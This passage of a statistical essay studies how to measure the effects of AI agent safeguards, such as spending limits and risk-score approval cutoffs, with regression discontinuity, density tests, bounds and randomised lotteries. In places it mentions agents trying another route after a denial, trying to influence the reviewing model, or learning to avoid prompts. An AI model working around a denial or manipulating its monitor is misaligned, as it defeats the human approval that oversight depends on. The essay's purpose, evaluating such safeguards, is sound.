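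Phone payments have no such limit, according to the BBC's *Unlimited contactless cards may lead to spending sprees*, so they could provide a comparison. If card payments clustered just below £100 and phone payments did not, price endings would be an unlikely explanation. But younger people are especially likely to pay by phone, so the analyst would need to compare similar customers and shops.

### How strong is the response?

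A company considering raising its limit to $150, or making its prompt quicker to approve, needs to know how much users would give up to avoid a prompt. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that an analyst cannot infer this from the amount of bunching without assuming something about what people would otherwise have chosen.

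In a simple model, everyone who would have exceeded the limit *c* by no more than Δ dollars moves down to it. The number who move is

$$B=\int_{c}^{c+\Delta} f_0(x)\,dx$$

where *f*₀(*x*) is the number of purchases per dollar at price *x* if there were no limit. The analyst can estimate *B*, but both Δ and *f*₀ are unknown. Suppose 220 purchases moved. If there would have been 80 per dollar above the limit, users were willing to cut up to $2.75 from an order. If there would have been only 40 per dollar, they were willing to cut up to $5.50. The same bunching fits a weak response by many users or a strong response by few.

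Analysts usually fill the gap by assuming a shape for the missing part of the distribution. Blomquist and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters at a kink in American income tax in the 1960s. They estimated the elasticity, which is the percentage by which reported income rises when taxpayers keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. The bounds in the last column assume only that the missing part stays between its values at the two edges.

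| Incomes left out around the kink | Straight-line method | Polynomial method | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within $1,000 | 0.088 | 0.156 | 0.036 to 0.144 |
| Within $2,000 | 0.157 | 0.247 | 0 to 0.385 |
| Within $3,000 | 0.335 | 0.378 | 0 to 0.908 |
| Within $4,000 | 0.390 | 0.454 | 0 to 1.516 |

The estimates roughly triple or quadruple as the excluded range widens, and the bounds soon become too wide to be useful for policy. Analysts often choose that range by looking at a graph, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the bandwidth in a regression discontinuity.

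Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, agree that a kink alone cannot identify the elasticity, but argue that a notch can. In their model, nobody chooses an amount just above a notch, and the strength of the response can be calculated from the width of the empty range. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this depends on a particular formula for people's preferences and that real data generally have no empty range. Their objection applies to the invented limit, where 300 purchases remain in the first bin above $100.

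For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues propose limiting how steeply the missing part of the distribution can rise or fall, which gives a range for the elasticity. They also use people's observed characteristics to predict what those people would have chosen. For self-employed married people who could claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, the straight-line method gives an elasticity of 0.77. Using characteristics gives 0.55, and a conservative limit on steepness gives a lower bound of 0.48. They recommend reporting several methods, since agreement suggests the assumptions matter little. The estimates agreed for unmarried self-employed people.

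*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) also derives a range instead of a single value, without assuming a specific formula for how people choose. In its analysis, bunching is compelling evidence of some response if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. Purchase amounts would not be smooth because shop prices cluster at $99.99, so an agent study would need comparison users even to establish that a response exists.

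Comparing users with different spending limits could also help to measure the elasticity. In an earlier version of their work, Blomquist and colleagues showed that differences in the rules people face can identify it if the distribution of preferences is the same under each set of rules. Users with $50, $100 and $200 limits face different rules, but if they chose those limits to suit their shopping, the distribution of preferences probably differs between the groups.

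## How does manipulation of the score or amount break the comparison?

Manipulation breaks the comparison when someone controls the score or amount precisely enough to choose which side of the threshold it falls on, and does so more often for some kinds of users or actions than for others. Influence short of this is usually harmless.

### Precise and imprecise control

Lee (2008), in *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections*, illustrates the difference with elections. Experienced and hard-working candidates win more votes, so winners in general differ from losers. But no candidate controls the exact count, so a candidate in a very close race is about as likely to finish just above 50 percent as just below it. Narrow winners should therefore be similar to narrow losers.

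Lee's condition applies to each type of person separately. Let *w* stand for everything about a user that affects the outcome, and let *f*(*x* | *w*) be the density of purchases at price *x* for users of that type. If this density is continuous at the cutoff for every type, Bayes' rule gives the mix of types at each price:

$$g(w \mid x)=\frac{f(x \mid w)\,g(w)}{f(x)}$$

Here *g*(*w*) is how common the type is overall. Nothing on the right-hand side jumps at the cutoff, so the mix of types doesn't jump either.

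Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to find a coat for about $100. Stock, tax and delivery charges determine whether the total comes to $97 or $103. Hurried users may aim lower than careful ones and so be more common at $80 than at $120, but each user is still about as likely to end up at $99.50 as at $100.50. A user who sees a total of $104 and asks for something under $100, however, has precise control and almost no chance of ending up just above the limit.

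In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, McCrary (2007) calls these two cases partial and complete manipulation. One of his examples of complete manipulation is an American civil rights law that covers only firms with at least 15 employees. An owner who wants to discriminate, and would otherwise employ 15 or 16 people, can stop hiring at 14.

It can be hard to tell how much chance determines which side of a threshold a case falls on. Lee found that districts a party barely won between 1946 and 1998 had similar earlier characteristics to districts it barely lost. Later researchers found that incumbents won a suspiciously large share of very close House races, and that the imbalance grew as the vote share approached 50 percent. An analyst should therefore also check for differences in a narrow window around the threshold, since lines fitted over a wide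 window can miss them.

### Hurried users who avoid the prompt

In an invented example, 1,000 purchases would fall just below a $100 limit and 1,000 just above it if nobody tried to avoid the prompt. Each purchase comes from a different user. A quarter of users are hurried and dispute 6 percent of their purchases, while the rest dispute 2 percent. The prompt has no effect on disputes, so the dispute rate would be 3 percent on both sides.

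Now suppose 200 hurried users with purchases just above $100 change their orders to stay below it. The group below has 1,200 purchases, 450 of them by hurried users, and 42 disputes, or 3.5 percent. The group above has 800 purchases, 50 of them by hurried users, and 18 disputes, or 2.25 percent. The analyst would conclude that the prompt cuts the dispute rate by 1.25 percentage points, although it has no effect.

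A larger log would not remove the bias, because the same kinds of users would keep moving across the threshold. If careful users avoided the prompt instead, the bias would reverse and the prompt would seem to cause disputes.

### Agents that try again after a denial

A coding agent may try another route after a denial, as Codex often did in OpenAI's snapshot. If the new action scores just below the cutoff, the log will include a case there that would not exist without the denial.

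Suppose 100 actions score just below 80 and 100 score just above it, each for a different task. Users later undo the work on 10 percent of the tasks on each side, and denials have no effect on whether they do. After 20 of the denials, the agent proposes a second action that scores just below 80. These 20 tasks are unusually awkward, and users undo the work on 25 percent of them.

If the analyst counts every action, the group below grows to 120 and its rate rises to 12.5 percent, so denials seem to reduce undone work by 2.5 points. If the analyst keeps only the last action for each task, the 20 awkward tasks also drop out of the group above, whose rate falls to 6.25 percent, and the false benefit grows to 6.25 points.

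Only actions above the line get a second score, which biases the comparison even if the agent doesn't know the cutoff or aim for 79. An agent may also try to influence the reviewer, and OpenAI monitors for such attempts. If an attempt succeeded, some dangerous actions would fall below the line among safer ones.

### Scores chosen to fit a verdict

A reviewing model can sort actions around a threshold even if no user or agent is trying to avoid it. The answer format in *Add guardian approval MVP* puts the risk level before the risk score. A language model writes its answer in order, so it has normally written "medium" or "high" before it writes a number. It may then choose a number that fits the label.

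Suppose the reviewer treats all actions involving passwords as high-risk and gives all 500 of them scores from 80 to 84. It gives 500 other borderline actions scores from 75 to 79. Users undo 15 percent of the password actions and 5 percent of the others, regardless of what the safeguard does. The undo rate jumps by 10 percentage points at the cutoff, even though each side has the same number of actions.

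The company can test this more directly than Lee could with elections, because it can score the same action again. If it has kept the transcripts and the exact version of the model, it can run the reviewer 50 times on each borderline action. An action whose scores range from 76 to 84, with no jump in frequency at 80, fits Lee's condition. If the password actions never score below 80 and the others never reach it, the reviewer is sorting them precisely.

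Asking for the score before the verdict might reduce the problem, though the model could still reach a verdict in its reasoning before it gives the score. Repeated scoring also can't detect sorting that happened earlier, such as when an agent chose which action to propose.

### Cutoffs set after seeing the data

The company operating the agent can cause the same problem by choosing where to put the cutoff. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors approval and rejection rates, user overrides and commands that reviewers often flag. A company with such data might notice that harmful actions become much more common at a score of 80 and set the prompts to start there. Actions at 80 would then be more likely to be harmful than those at 79 even without a prompt, and the analyst would attribute the difference to the prompt.

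The analyst can avoid bias from a coincidental cluster of harm at 80 by using only actions scored after the company set the cutoff, because a coincidence should not recur. New data will still contain the cluster if it reflects a lasting difference between the actions, which the placebo test on data from before the prompts began can reveal. The analyst should also ask who chose the cutoff, when, and what they had seen.

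### Density tests

McCrary introduces his density test with a hypothetical drug trial. A doctor randomly assigns patients to two waiting rooms and plans to give the drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If patients learn of the plan, room A fills up. Similarly, too many purchases just below $100 suggest that users have adjusted the amounts to fall there.

The test has two steps. The analyst counts purchases in narrow price bins, none of which crosses the cutoff, and then fits a line to the counts on each side, giving more weight to bins near the cutoff. The test compares the heights of the two lines at the cutoff on a logarithmic scale:

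$$\hat\theta=\ln \hat f_+-\ln \hat f_-,\qquad SE(\hat\theta)=\sqrt{\frac{24}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{nh}\left(\frac{1}{\hat f_+}+\frac{1}{\hat f_-}\right)}$$

Here *f*₊ and *f*₋ are the densities just above and below the cutoff, *n* is the number of purchases and *h* is the bandwidth. If the purchases in the example are spread evenly over $20 on each side, there are 60 per dollar below the cutoff and 40 above it. With a bandwidth of $20, the estimate is ln(40/60) = −0.41, with a standard error of 0.10. This is about four standard errors from zero, so the test rejects a continuous density.

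The bin width matters little as long as it is less than about a tenth of the bandwidth, but the bandwidth matters a great deal. McCrary recommends using a smaller bandwidth than the one that best estimates the density, to reduce bias. In most of his simulations, the test wrongly found a jump in 4 to 7 percent of samples, close to the intended 5 percent.

He also tried it on votes. He found no jump at 50 percent in popular elections to the House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, but strong evidence of one in House members' votes on bills from 1857 to 2004, where members can trade support and see how others vote.

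A newer kind of density test doesn't use bins. It calculates the share of all purchases at or below each price and fits a smooth curve to these shares on each side of the $100 cutoff. The curve's slope is the density, so the test compares the two slopes at the cutoff. The analyst still has to choose a bandwidth.

Neither test suits whole-number risk scores well, because both treat the running variable as continuous. *Score manipulation, density continuity and intent‐to‐treat effect for regression discontinuity* cites Frandsen's 2017 test for whole numbers.

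### What a density test can miss

A continuous density is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. The table shows why, with the same users and a prompt that still has no effect.

| Who changes an order | Purchases below | Disputed below | Purchases above | Disputed above | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 3.0% | 1,000 | 3.0% | 0 |
| 200 hurried users move below | 1,200 | 3.5% | 800 | 2.25% | −1.25 points |
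| 200 users of both kinds, in proportion, move below | 1,200 | 3.0% | 800 | 3.0% | 0 |
| 200 hurried users move below and 200 others move above | 1,000 | 3.8% | 1,000 | 2.2% | −1.6 points |

In the third row, the data fail a density test, but the estimate is correct because the users who moved were typical. In the last row, the data pass the test, but the bias is the largest in the table. This could happen if some careful users add an item to their order so that the agent shows them the total before buying.

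McCrary gives similar examples in which teachers grade a test that decides who must attend summer school. If they give extra points to randomly chosen students who barely failed, the density of scores jumps at the cutoff but the comparison remains valid. If they fail some students who would benefit from summer school and pass an equal number whom it would harm, the density test detects no manipulation and summer school looks better than it is. He concludes that the test may not be informative unless manipulation moves everyone in the same direction.

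A continuous density may not rule out bias, even when manipulation runs in only one direction. In the two-score model of *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, it does rule out bias from one-directional feedback, but Hait cautions that this result doesn't extend to every one-directional distortion. In *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Ishihara and Sawada (2020) set out restrictions on manipulation under which a density test can detect a threat to the design. An analyst has to justify these restrictions using knowledge of how users and agents behave.

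A test can also miss a real jump when there is too little data. With 120 purchases below the line and 80 above it, the standard error in the shopping example rises to 0.32, and the estimate of −0.41 is no longer statistically significant, even though the expected bias is still 1.25 points.

Checking user characteristics can reveal sorting that a density test misses. Suppose the log records how quickly each user answered past prompts, which identifies the hurried users. In the last row of the table, hurried users make 45 percent of the purchases below the cutoff and 5 percent of those above it. The check works only if the log contains something related to the reason people moved. Account age, for example, may be unrelated to being in a hurry.

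Researchers rely heavily on density tests. According to *Score manipulation, density continuity and intent‐to‐treat effect for regression discontinuity*, published studies whose data fail McCrary's density test are extremely rare. Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, criticise the usual practice of proceeding as normal when the data pass and abandoning the cutoff when they fail. Data may pass only because the sample is small, and data that fail may still be informative.

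### Bounds on the effect

Gerard and colleagues instead use the size of the density jump to calculate how wrong the estimate could be. They assume that some cases always end up on the favourable side of the cutoff and that the rest satisfy the usual assumptions of a regression discontinuity. Their version puts the excess cases above the cutoff, so the two sides must be swapped for the shopping example.

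Call users who would never let a purchase land just above $100 avoiders. All 800 purchases above the limit then come from other users. These other users have a continuous density, so they should account for about 800 purchases just below the limit as well. That leaves 400 of the 1,200 purchases there, or a third, for the avoiders. In general, the suspect share is

$$\pi=1-\frac{f_+}{f_-}=1-\frac{800}{1{,}200}=\frac{1}{3}$$

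Only 200 of the 400 suspects moved. The other 200 would have bought something just below $100 anyway, but would have avoided the prompt if their orders had come to slightly more. They also have to be excluded from the comparison, because users like them are missing from the group just above $100.

The analyst cannot tell which 400 purchases are suspect, so the method considers the two extremes. If the suspects account for none of the 42 disputes, the other 800 purchases have a dispute rate of 42/800, or 5.25 percent. If the suspects account for all of them, the other purchases have a rate of zero. The rate above the limit is 2.25 percent, so the effect of the prompt on users who are not avoiders lies between

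$$2.25-5.25=-3.0 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.25-0=+2.25 \text{ percentage points}$$

The prompt's true effect in the example is zero. The avoiders are all hurried and dispute 24 of their 400 purchases. The other 800 purchases have 18 disputes, the same 2.25 percent rate as above the limit. The bounds contain the true effect, but they are too wide to show whether the prompt helps or harms.

For a rare outcome, even a little manipulation makes it impossible to establish a benefit. If 3.5 percent of cases below the limit are disputed and 3.5 percent are suspect, the suspect cases could account for every dispute, so the rate among the rest could be zero. A common outcome is more useful. If users inspect 30 percent of later purchases and 10 percent of the cases are suspect, the inspection rate among the rest must be between about 22 and 33 percent.

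User characteristics can also narrow the range. Suppose the analyst can identify hurried users from the log. The other users make 750 purchases on each side of the limit, so none of their purchases are suspect, and their 15 disputes below the limit cannot have come from avoiders. The upper bound falls from +2.25 to about +0.4 points, while the lower bound stays at −3.0. If the analyst can defend the assumption that avoiders dispute purchases at least as often as other users, the lower bound rises to −1.25 points, the original estimate.

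The bounds require the density to be continuous among users who do not avoid the prompt, but prices such as $99.99 make it jump at the limit. If such prices alone would put 1,050 purchases below the limit and 950 above it, the suspect share is about 26 percent rather than 33. Goods at these prices may also have different dispute rates. The method allows for users who avoid the prompt by buying without the agent. Their logged purchases are all below $100 and count among the suspects.

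Bounds cannot handle a reviewer that gives every password action a score above 80 and every other action a score below 80, because no group is left that could have fallen on either side. Bounds also require extra care when some users have standing rules, because the avoiders may then include both prompted and unprompted cases. Gerard and colleagues search over every split consistent with the data, but dropping those users first is simpler.

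The figures above do not account for chance variation. Gerard and colleagues provide confidence intervals that remain valid whether or not there is manipulation. Ordinary methods are unreliable when the estimated suspect share is close to zero, so the procedure uses a somewhat larger share in that case. They apply it to unemployment insurance in Brazil and find significant evidence of manipulation at an eligibility cutoff. Even so, their bounds imply that taking up the insurance increased the time it covered by at least 35.4 days.

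For whole-number scores, *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) proposes another way to calculate bounds. It first estimates what the distribution would look like without manipulation, assuming that it is log-concave, which means roughly that the counts rise to a single peak and fall away without bumps. A reviewing model that gives scores of 70, 80 and 90 unusually often would probably violate that assumption.

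All of this leaves out the effect on avoiders, who never see a prompt near the limit. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) derives bounds on the average effect at the cutoff for everyone, including people who manipulate the running variable. Without any assumption about how avoiders in the shopping example would respond to a prompt, that average could be anywhere from −2.4 to +19.7 points. The effect on non-avoiders alone is still useful to a company considering a small change in the limit, because avoiders would probably stay below the new limit too, and the change would mainly affect everyone else.

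### Leaving out cases next to the cutoff

A common remedy is to use the donut test to produce the main estimate. If users only move purchases from the $100 to $105 range into the $95 to $100 range, the analyst can leave out both ranges and fit lines to the remaining purchases. In the shopping example, the dispute rate is 3 percent on both sides of the gap, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

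The gap has to cover every price users moved from or to. If some gave up $112 coats for $98 ones, hurried users are also missing between $105 and $115, and a gap that ends at $105 leaves some of the bias. Estimating the excess and the shortfall can help the analyst choose the gap, but a small shortfall spread over many prices is easy to miss.

Leaving out the purchases nearest the cutoff also makes the estimate less precise, because they provide the most information about outcomes there. With a $20 bandwidth, evenly spread purchases and equal weights, leaving out the nearest $5 on each side makes the standard error about 75 percent larger. Leaving out the nearest $15 above the limit makes the standard error on that side about twelve times as large. To compensate, the analyst would have to use a wider bandwidth and rely more on the assumption that the fitted lines stay straight.

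Gerard and colleagues object to the method because it estimates an effect for people who may never be at the cutoff. The lines predict what would happen at $100 if nobody avoided the prompt, and this prediction requires strong assumptions about how avoidance works. In their view, this conflicts with the purpose of a regression discontinuity, which is to compare real cases close to the cutoff.

### Using the first proposal

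Agent logs may offer a better remedy. If the agent first proposes a $104 coat and the user then asks for a cheaper one, the log can record both totals. The analyst can use the first total as the running variable, because the user had not yet reacted to it.

In the shopping example, this restores the 1,000 purchases on each side. Just above the limit, 800 first proposals lead to a prompt and 200 lead to a cheaper order without one. The design is fuzzy because crossing the limit raises the chance of a prompt by only 80 percentage points. The dispute rate is 3 percent on both sides, so the estimated effect is 0/0.80 = 0, which is correct.

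The method assumes that crossing the limit affects disputes only through the prompt, but users who avoid the prompt also end up with different coats. Suppose the cheaper coats disappoint them and raise their dispute rate from 6 to 8 percent. That adds 4 disputes per 1,000 first proposals, a jump of 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.80 makes the prompt appear to raise disputes by 0.5 points. The undivided 0.4 is a valid estimate of the limit's effect on purchases that start just above it, including the results of avoidance. A company may care more about that effect than about the prompt's alone.

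For coding agents, the equivalent is the first score in a series of attempts to do the same thing. Using that score removes the false benefit from retries, as long as the analyst can tell which attempts belong together. This is easy when an agent fails to send a file one way and then tries another, but may not be when the agent changes its whole plan.

Users and agents can manipulate even the first proposal. A user who knows the limit may say "under $100" at the start, and an agent that has learned to avoid interruptions may never propose the $104 coat. The method also doesn't correct for a reviewer that decides on a verdict and then picks a score to match, or a company that chooses the cutoff after seeing the data.

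### Hiding the cutoff

A company could also keep the cutoff secret. McCrary notes that manipulation is more likely when a rule is public, and that there is no time for it when a programme is announced as it takes effect. If a company introduces a default limit without notice, the first purchases afterwards are therefore less likely to be sorted around the limit than later ones, although there may be few of these early purchases.

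Cutoffs rarely stay secret. A user who gets a prompt at $104 but not at $97 already knows roughly where the limit is, and the cutoff of 80 in Codex was in the published code. Varying the cutoff at random would make it harder to learn.

Hiding a spending limit also has disadvantages for users, who need to know how much an agent can spend without asking. Walmart cannot hide its limits because customers choose their own. Secrecy may also change the behaviour under study, since users who do not know about a limit cannot feel protected by it. Secrecy makes more sense for a risk score, which users do not need to see to judge a proposed action. Even then, hiding the cutoff does not stop an agent from trying again after a denial.

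## Would moving or randomising the cutoff give a better answer?

Both would help, and randomising would help more. If a company moves its cutoff, the analyst can subtract the effects of other rules that start at the same value. If it randomly decides whether to prompt the user about some borderline actions, the analyst no longer has to assume that actions on either side of the cutoff are comparable, and needs only about a quarter as many actions. Neither change shows how much less careful users become because they know the agent has a safeguard.

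### Two jumps instead of one

In an invented example, a coding agent asks for confirmation and shows a red badge whenever an action's risk score is 80 or more. The company then lowers the cutoff for confirmation to 70 and leaves the badge at 80, so the only change is that actions scoring 70 to 79 now trigger a prompt. The table shows the jump, in percentage points, in the share of later unprompted actions that users inspect.

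| Score | Jump with prompts from 80 | Jump with prompts from 70 | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

After the change, actions on both sides of 80 trigger a prompt, so the remaining jump of 1 point comes from the badge. Subtracting that from the original 3 points leaves 2 for the prompt. At 70, there was already a jump of half a point before prompts started there, perhaps because the reviewer gives round scores to a different kind of action. Subtracting that half point leaves 1.5 points for the prompt at 70.

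Economists call this a difference in discontinuities. For a new cutoff, the estimate is

$$\tau_{DD}=\big(Y^{+}_{\text{after}}-Y^{-}_{\text{after}}\big)-\big(Y^{+}_{\text{before}}-Y^{-}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

where *Y*⁺ and *Y*⁻ are the average outcomes just above and just below it.

Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016), in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, set out the assumptions behind the method and used it to study Italian towns. In 1999 Italy limited the growth of municipal deficits, and in 2001 it exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Mayors' pay also rises at 5,000, so a regression discontinuity using only data from after 2001 would mix the effects of the two policies. Subtracting the pre-2001 jump at the same threshold removes the effect of pay. They found that the exemption raised deficits by about 20 euros per resident, although the estimate varied with the bandwidth.

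### What has to stay the same

The method allows other rules to start at the cutoff, but their effect must not change between the two periods. If users stopped noticing the red badge, the jump at 80 would shrink for a reason unrelated to the prompt. The estimate also applies only to actions that the other rule treats in the same way. To extend the 2-point effect at 80 to actions with a badge, the analyst has to assume that the badge and the prompt do not strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

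Sorting around the cutoff is less of a problem in a difference-in-discontinuities design than in an ordinary regression discontinuity. According to *Geographic Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2021), the design tolerates sorting that stays the same over time. A reviewer that always scores password actions above 80 would add the same bias to both jumps, and the subtraction would remove it. The subtraction would not remove bias from shoppers who start keeping orders under a new $50 limit, because they had no reason to do so before.

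Grembi and colleagues propose estimating the jump in several earlier periods to see whether it was already changing, testing whether the jump in the number of cases changed, and looking for changes in characteristics that the new rule could not have affected. A company should also avoid replacing its reviewing model when it moves the cutoff, since a score of 70 from the new model may not mean the same as a 70 from the old one.

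Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2024), in *Difference-in-Discontinuities*, subtract each town's earlier outcome from its later one and estimate a single jump in the difference. This requires each unit to appear in both periods with the same value of the running variable. An agent's action happens only once, so the analyst would have to estimate a separate jump for each period and subtract one from the other. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the standard error of their difference is about 41 percent larger than that of either jump.

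### A risk-score cutoff in Kentucky's courts

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this method on a system much like an agent's reviewer. Kentucky gave each arrested person 0 to 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. Court officers told judges only whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk people without money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

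Comparing people with 13 and 14 points after the law mixes the effect of the recommendation with the effect of hearing the word "high". Judges could also hear that word before June 2011, so Albright subtracted the jump between 13 and 14 points from before the law. But the law also made discussing the risk level compulsory rather than optional, so the word's effect may have grown.

To correct for this, Albright looked at the line between 5 and 6 points, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. The jumps there before and after the law suggest that judges had already used risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Albright's corrected estimate is that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for cases near the line between moderate and high risk. The full data set has about 131,000 cases.

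Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a release that goes wrong if they followed a recommendation. If so, the judges took more risk because they felt protected, which is close to risk compensation. The evidence is indirect, since court records do not show what judges expected. The estimate also covers only the case in front of the judge, while the question for agents is mainly whether users take less care with later actions.

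### Why a general loss of care still cancels

Each jump is the difference between cases just above and just below a cutoff, so it leaves out anything that affects both sides equally, such as a general loss of care or any extra trust users gain because the agent now asks more often.

The analyst could look for a loss of care far from both cutoffs, such as among actions that score around 40. To rule out other causes, such as growing experience, a company could give the lower cutoff to a random half of its users. If users with the old cutoff inspect 12 percent of these actions and users with the lower cutoff inspect 11 percent, the lower cutoff has caused a general loss of care, measured here as a drop of 1 percentage point in inspections.

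That is still only the effect of moving the cutoff by ten points. It leaves out any care both groups lost when the company first introduced the safeguard.

### Meta's threshold for automatic code review

Meta has moved a risk threshold of this kind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. A model predicts how likely each change is to cause a problem, such as a production incident, and expresses the risk as a percentile. Changes below the threshold can go on to further checks, including a review by a language model. Changes that fail any stage go to human reviewers.

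Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which made the safest half of changes eligible instead of the safest quarter. RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.31 percent. Adams and colleagues conclude that the move increased automation, but they report neither the earlier approval rate nor a statistical test, so the size of the increase is unknown.

They also report that engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These ratios do not show that relaxing the threshold was safe. RADAR selects low-risk changes, which would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The ratios also pool more than 535,000 changes that RADAR reviewed, so they could mask a rise in incidents among the newly eligible ones. Adams and colleagues say the comparison is not causal,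 and that Meta may have changed its models or validation rules around the same time.

Meta's logs could support a better analysis because Meta first let changes below the 25th risk percentile skip human review, then raised the threshold to the 50th. If human review prevents incidents, the jump in incidents should have moved from the 25th percentile to the 50th. It would be important to subtract any jump that existed at the same percentile before the threshold moved, because about 20 features at Meta use the same risk score and another of them might take effect at the same value.

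The design would be fuzzy because a change below the threshold can still fail a later check. *Fuzzy Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2018) extends the method to such cases, but assumes that crossing the cutoff changes the probability of treatment by the same amount for each rule that starts there.

Adams and colleagues measure whether RADAR approves code changes, how long the changes take, and whether they cause trouble, so even a sound estimate from these data would not show how users behave. To study risk compensation, Meta would have to measure whether engineers test their next change less thoroughly after RADAR approves one. RADAR notifies engineers when their changes pass its first step, so they could respond this way.

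### A lottery near the cutoff

A company can also use a tie-breaker design, which randomises decisions near the cutoff and keeps the usual rule elsewhere. For example, an agent might never ask for confirmation of actions that score below 75, always ask for those that score 85 or more, and decide by coin flip for scores from 75 to 84.

*A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the idea to a 1969 paper by Campbell, in which a lottery decided only among people with the same score. A cautious company could copy this by flipping a coin only for actions that score exactly 80. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, cite a study of student aid in Nebraska that used a lottery across a wider band. The highest-ranked students received aid, the lowest-ranked did not, and the lottery decided for those in the middle.

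The agent flips the coin after the reviewer has assigned the score, so the result doesn't depend on how the reviewer chose that score. Prompted and unprompted actions in the band should therefore have the same mix of round scores, red badges and password commands, apart from chance differences. Comparing them also gives an average effect across ten scores instead of the effect at a single cutoff.

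Retries can undo these advantages, because an agent or user who gets a prompt can try again and may avoid it on a second coin flip. The company should flip once per task and apply the result to every retry. The analyst should then compare tasks by that result, even if some users later changed their request.

### How many actions each design needs

A lottery is more precise than a regression discontinuity because it compares two averages, while a regression discontinuity compares the ends of two fitted lines, where the estimates are least certain. With evenly spread scores and equal weights, the variance at the end of a line is four times the variance of the average for the same cases. Owen and Varian therefore find that a regression discontinuity needs four times as many cases as a full experiment. For scores that follow a bell-shaped distribution, Goldberger calculated in 1972 that it needs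 2.75 times as many.

A tie-breaker design falls between the two if the analyst also uses cases outside the band. Its efficiency relative to a regression discontinuity is

$$1+3\Delta^2(2-\Delta^2)$$

where Δ is the share of cases that the lottery decides. If the analyst uses scores from 70 to 89 and the lottery covers 75 to 84, Δ is 0.5 and the design is about 2.3 times as efficient. If the analyst uses only the cases in the band, Δ is 1 and the ratio is 4. The formula assumes that outcomes follow a straight line for prompted actions and another for unprompted ones.

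Suppose a prompt raises the chance that a user inspects the next unprompted action from 12 to 14 percent. The analyst wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this rise at the 5 percent significance level. With a lottery, the number of independent cases needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.12\times 0.88+0.14\times 0.86)}{(0.14-0.12)^2}\approx 4{,}430$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. A regression discontinuity needs about 17,700 cases on each side of the cutoff.

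To convert these into actions, assume that every 10,000 actions include five that score 75 to 79 and five that score 80 to 84. Flipping a coin for each of those ten would also split them into two groups of about five.

| Design | Cases in each group | Total actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for scores 75 to 84 | 4,430 | About 9 million |
| Regression discontinuity with the same scores | 17,700 | About 35 million |

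Assuming five cases on each side may be optimistic, because the reviewer denied only 7 of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. With one case on each side, the totals would be about 44 million and 177 million. Giving more weight to cases near the cutoff, as the triangular kernel does, raises the ratio between the designs from 4 to 4.8.

The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. A company might prefer to randomise by user, so that each user either always or never gets prompts in the band and a prompt on one action cannot affect an unprompted action by the same user. With ten cases per user and a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier clustering example, the company needs 2.8 times as many cases, or about 25 million actions. This is still fewer than a regression discontinuity needs with fully independent cases.

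### Is it acceptable to skip a prompt at random?

The main objection to a lottery is that the agent will carry out some risky actions without asking. In the 9-million-action example, about 4,430 actions score 80 to 84, and the lottery removes the prompt from half of them. It also adds about 2,200 prompts for actions that score 75 to 79.

Suppose 2 percent of the higher-scoring actions and 1.5 percent of the lower-scoring ones would do damage. Suppose also that users who see a prompt stop one in seven damaging actions, close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The lottery then lets through about six damaging actions that a prompt would have stopped, and the extra prompts stop about five others.

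A lottery barely changes the total harm, but it shifts the harm to different users, and one of them could permanently lose a database. A company that runs a lottery should exclude irreversible actions and decide in advance how much damage would make it stop. It should also tell users about the lottery, although users who know that a prompt depends on chance may rely on it less, which could change the behaviour under study.

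A lottery is easiest to justify when the company does not know whether prompts near the cutoff help. Raising the cutoff from 80 to 85 for everyone removes twice as many prompts from that range as the lottery does, and the company learns less. If users chose the cutoff themselves, a lottery is hardest to justify. A customer who sets a $100 limit expects the agent to ask before it buys a $104 coat, and the company should not decide at random whether to honour that choice.

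Owen and Varian describe the choice of band as a trade-off between precision and the benefit to people in the experiment. In their main model, the benefit of treatment rises steadily with the score, and the benefit lost by using a lottery rises with the square of the share of cases in it. Halving that share therefore cuts the loss by three quarters. They suggest choosing the smallest lottery that provides an acceptable fraction of the information from a full experiment. By their formula, a lottery for about 43 percent of cases provides half of that information.

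A company can randomise prompts without taking protection away from any user if it keeps them for every score of 80 or more and adds them at random for scores from 70 to 79. Some users would get extra interruptions, which may add to prompt fatigue. If scores are evenly spread, the ten-point band again contains ten cases per 10,000 actions, so about 9 million actions are enough. The result would help the company decide whether to lower its cutoff, but would be weaker evidence on whether to raise it, because the effect may differ for riskier actions.

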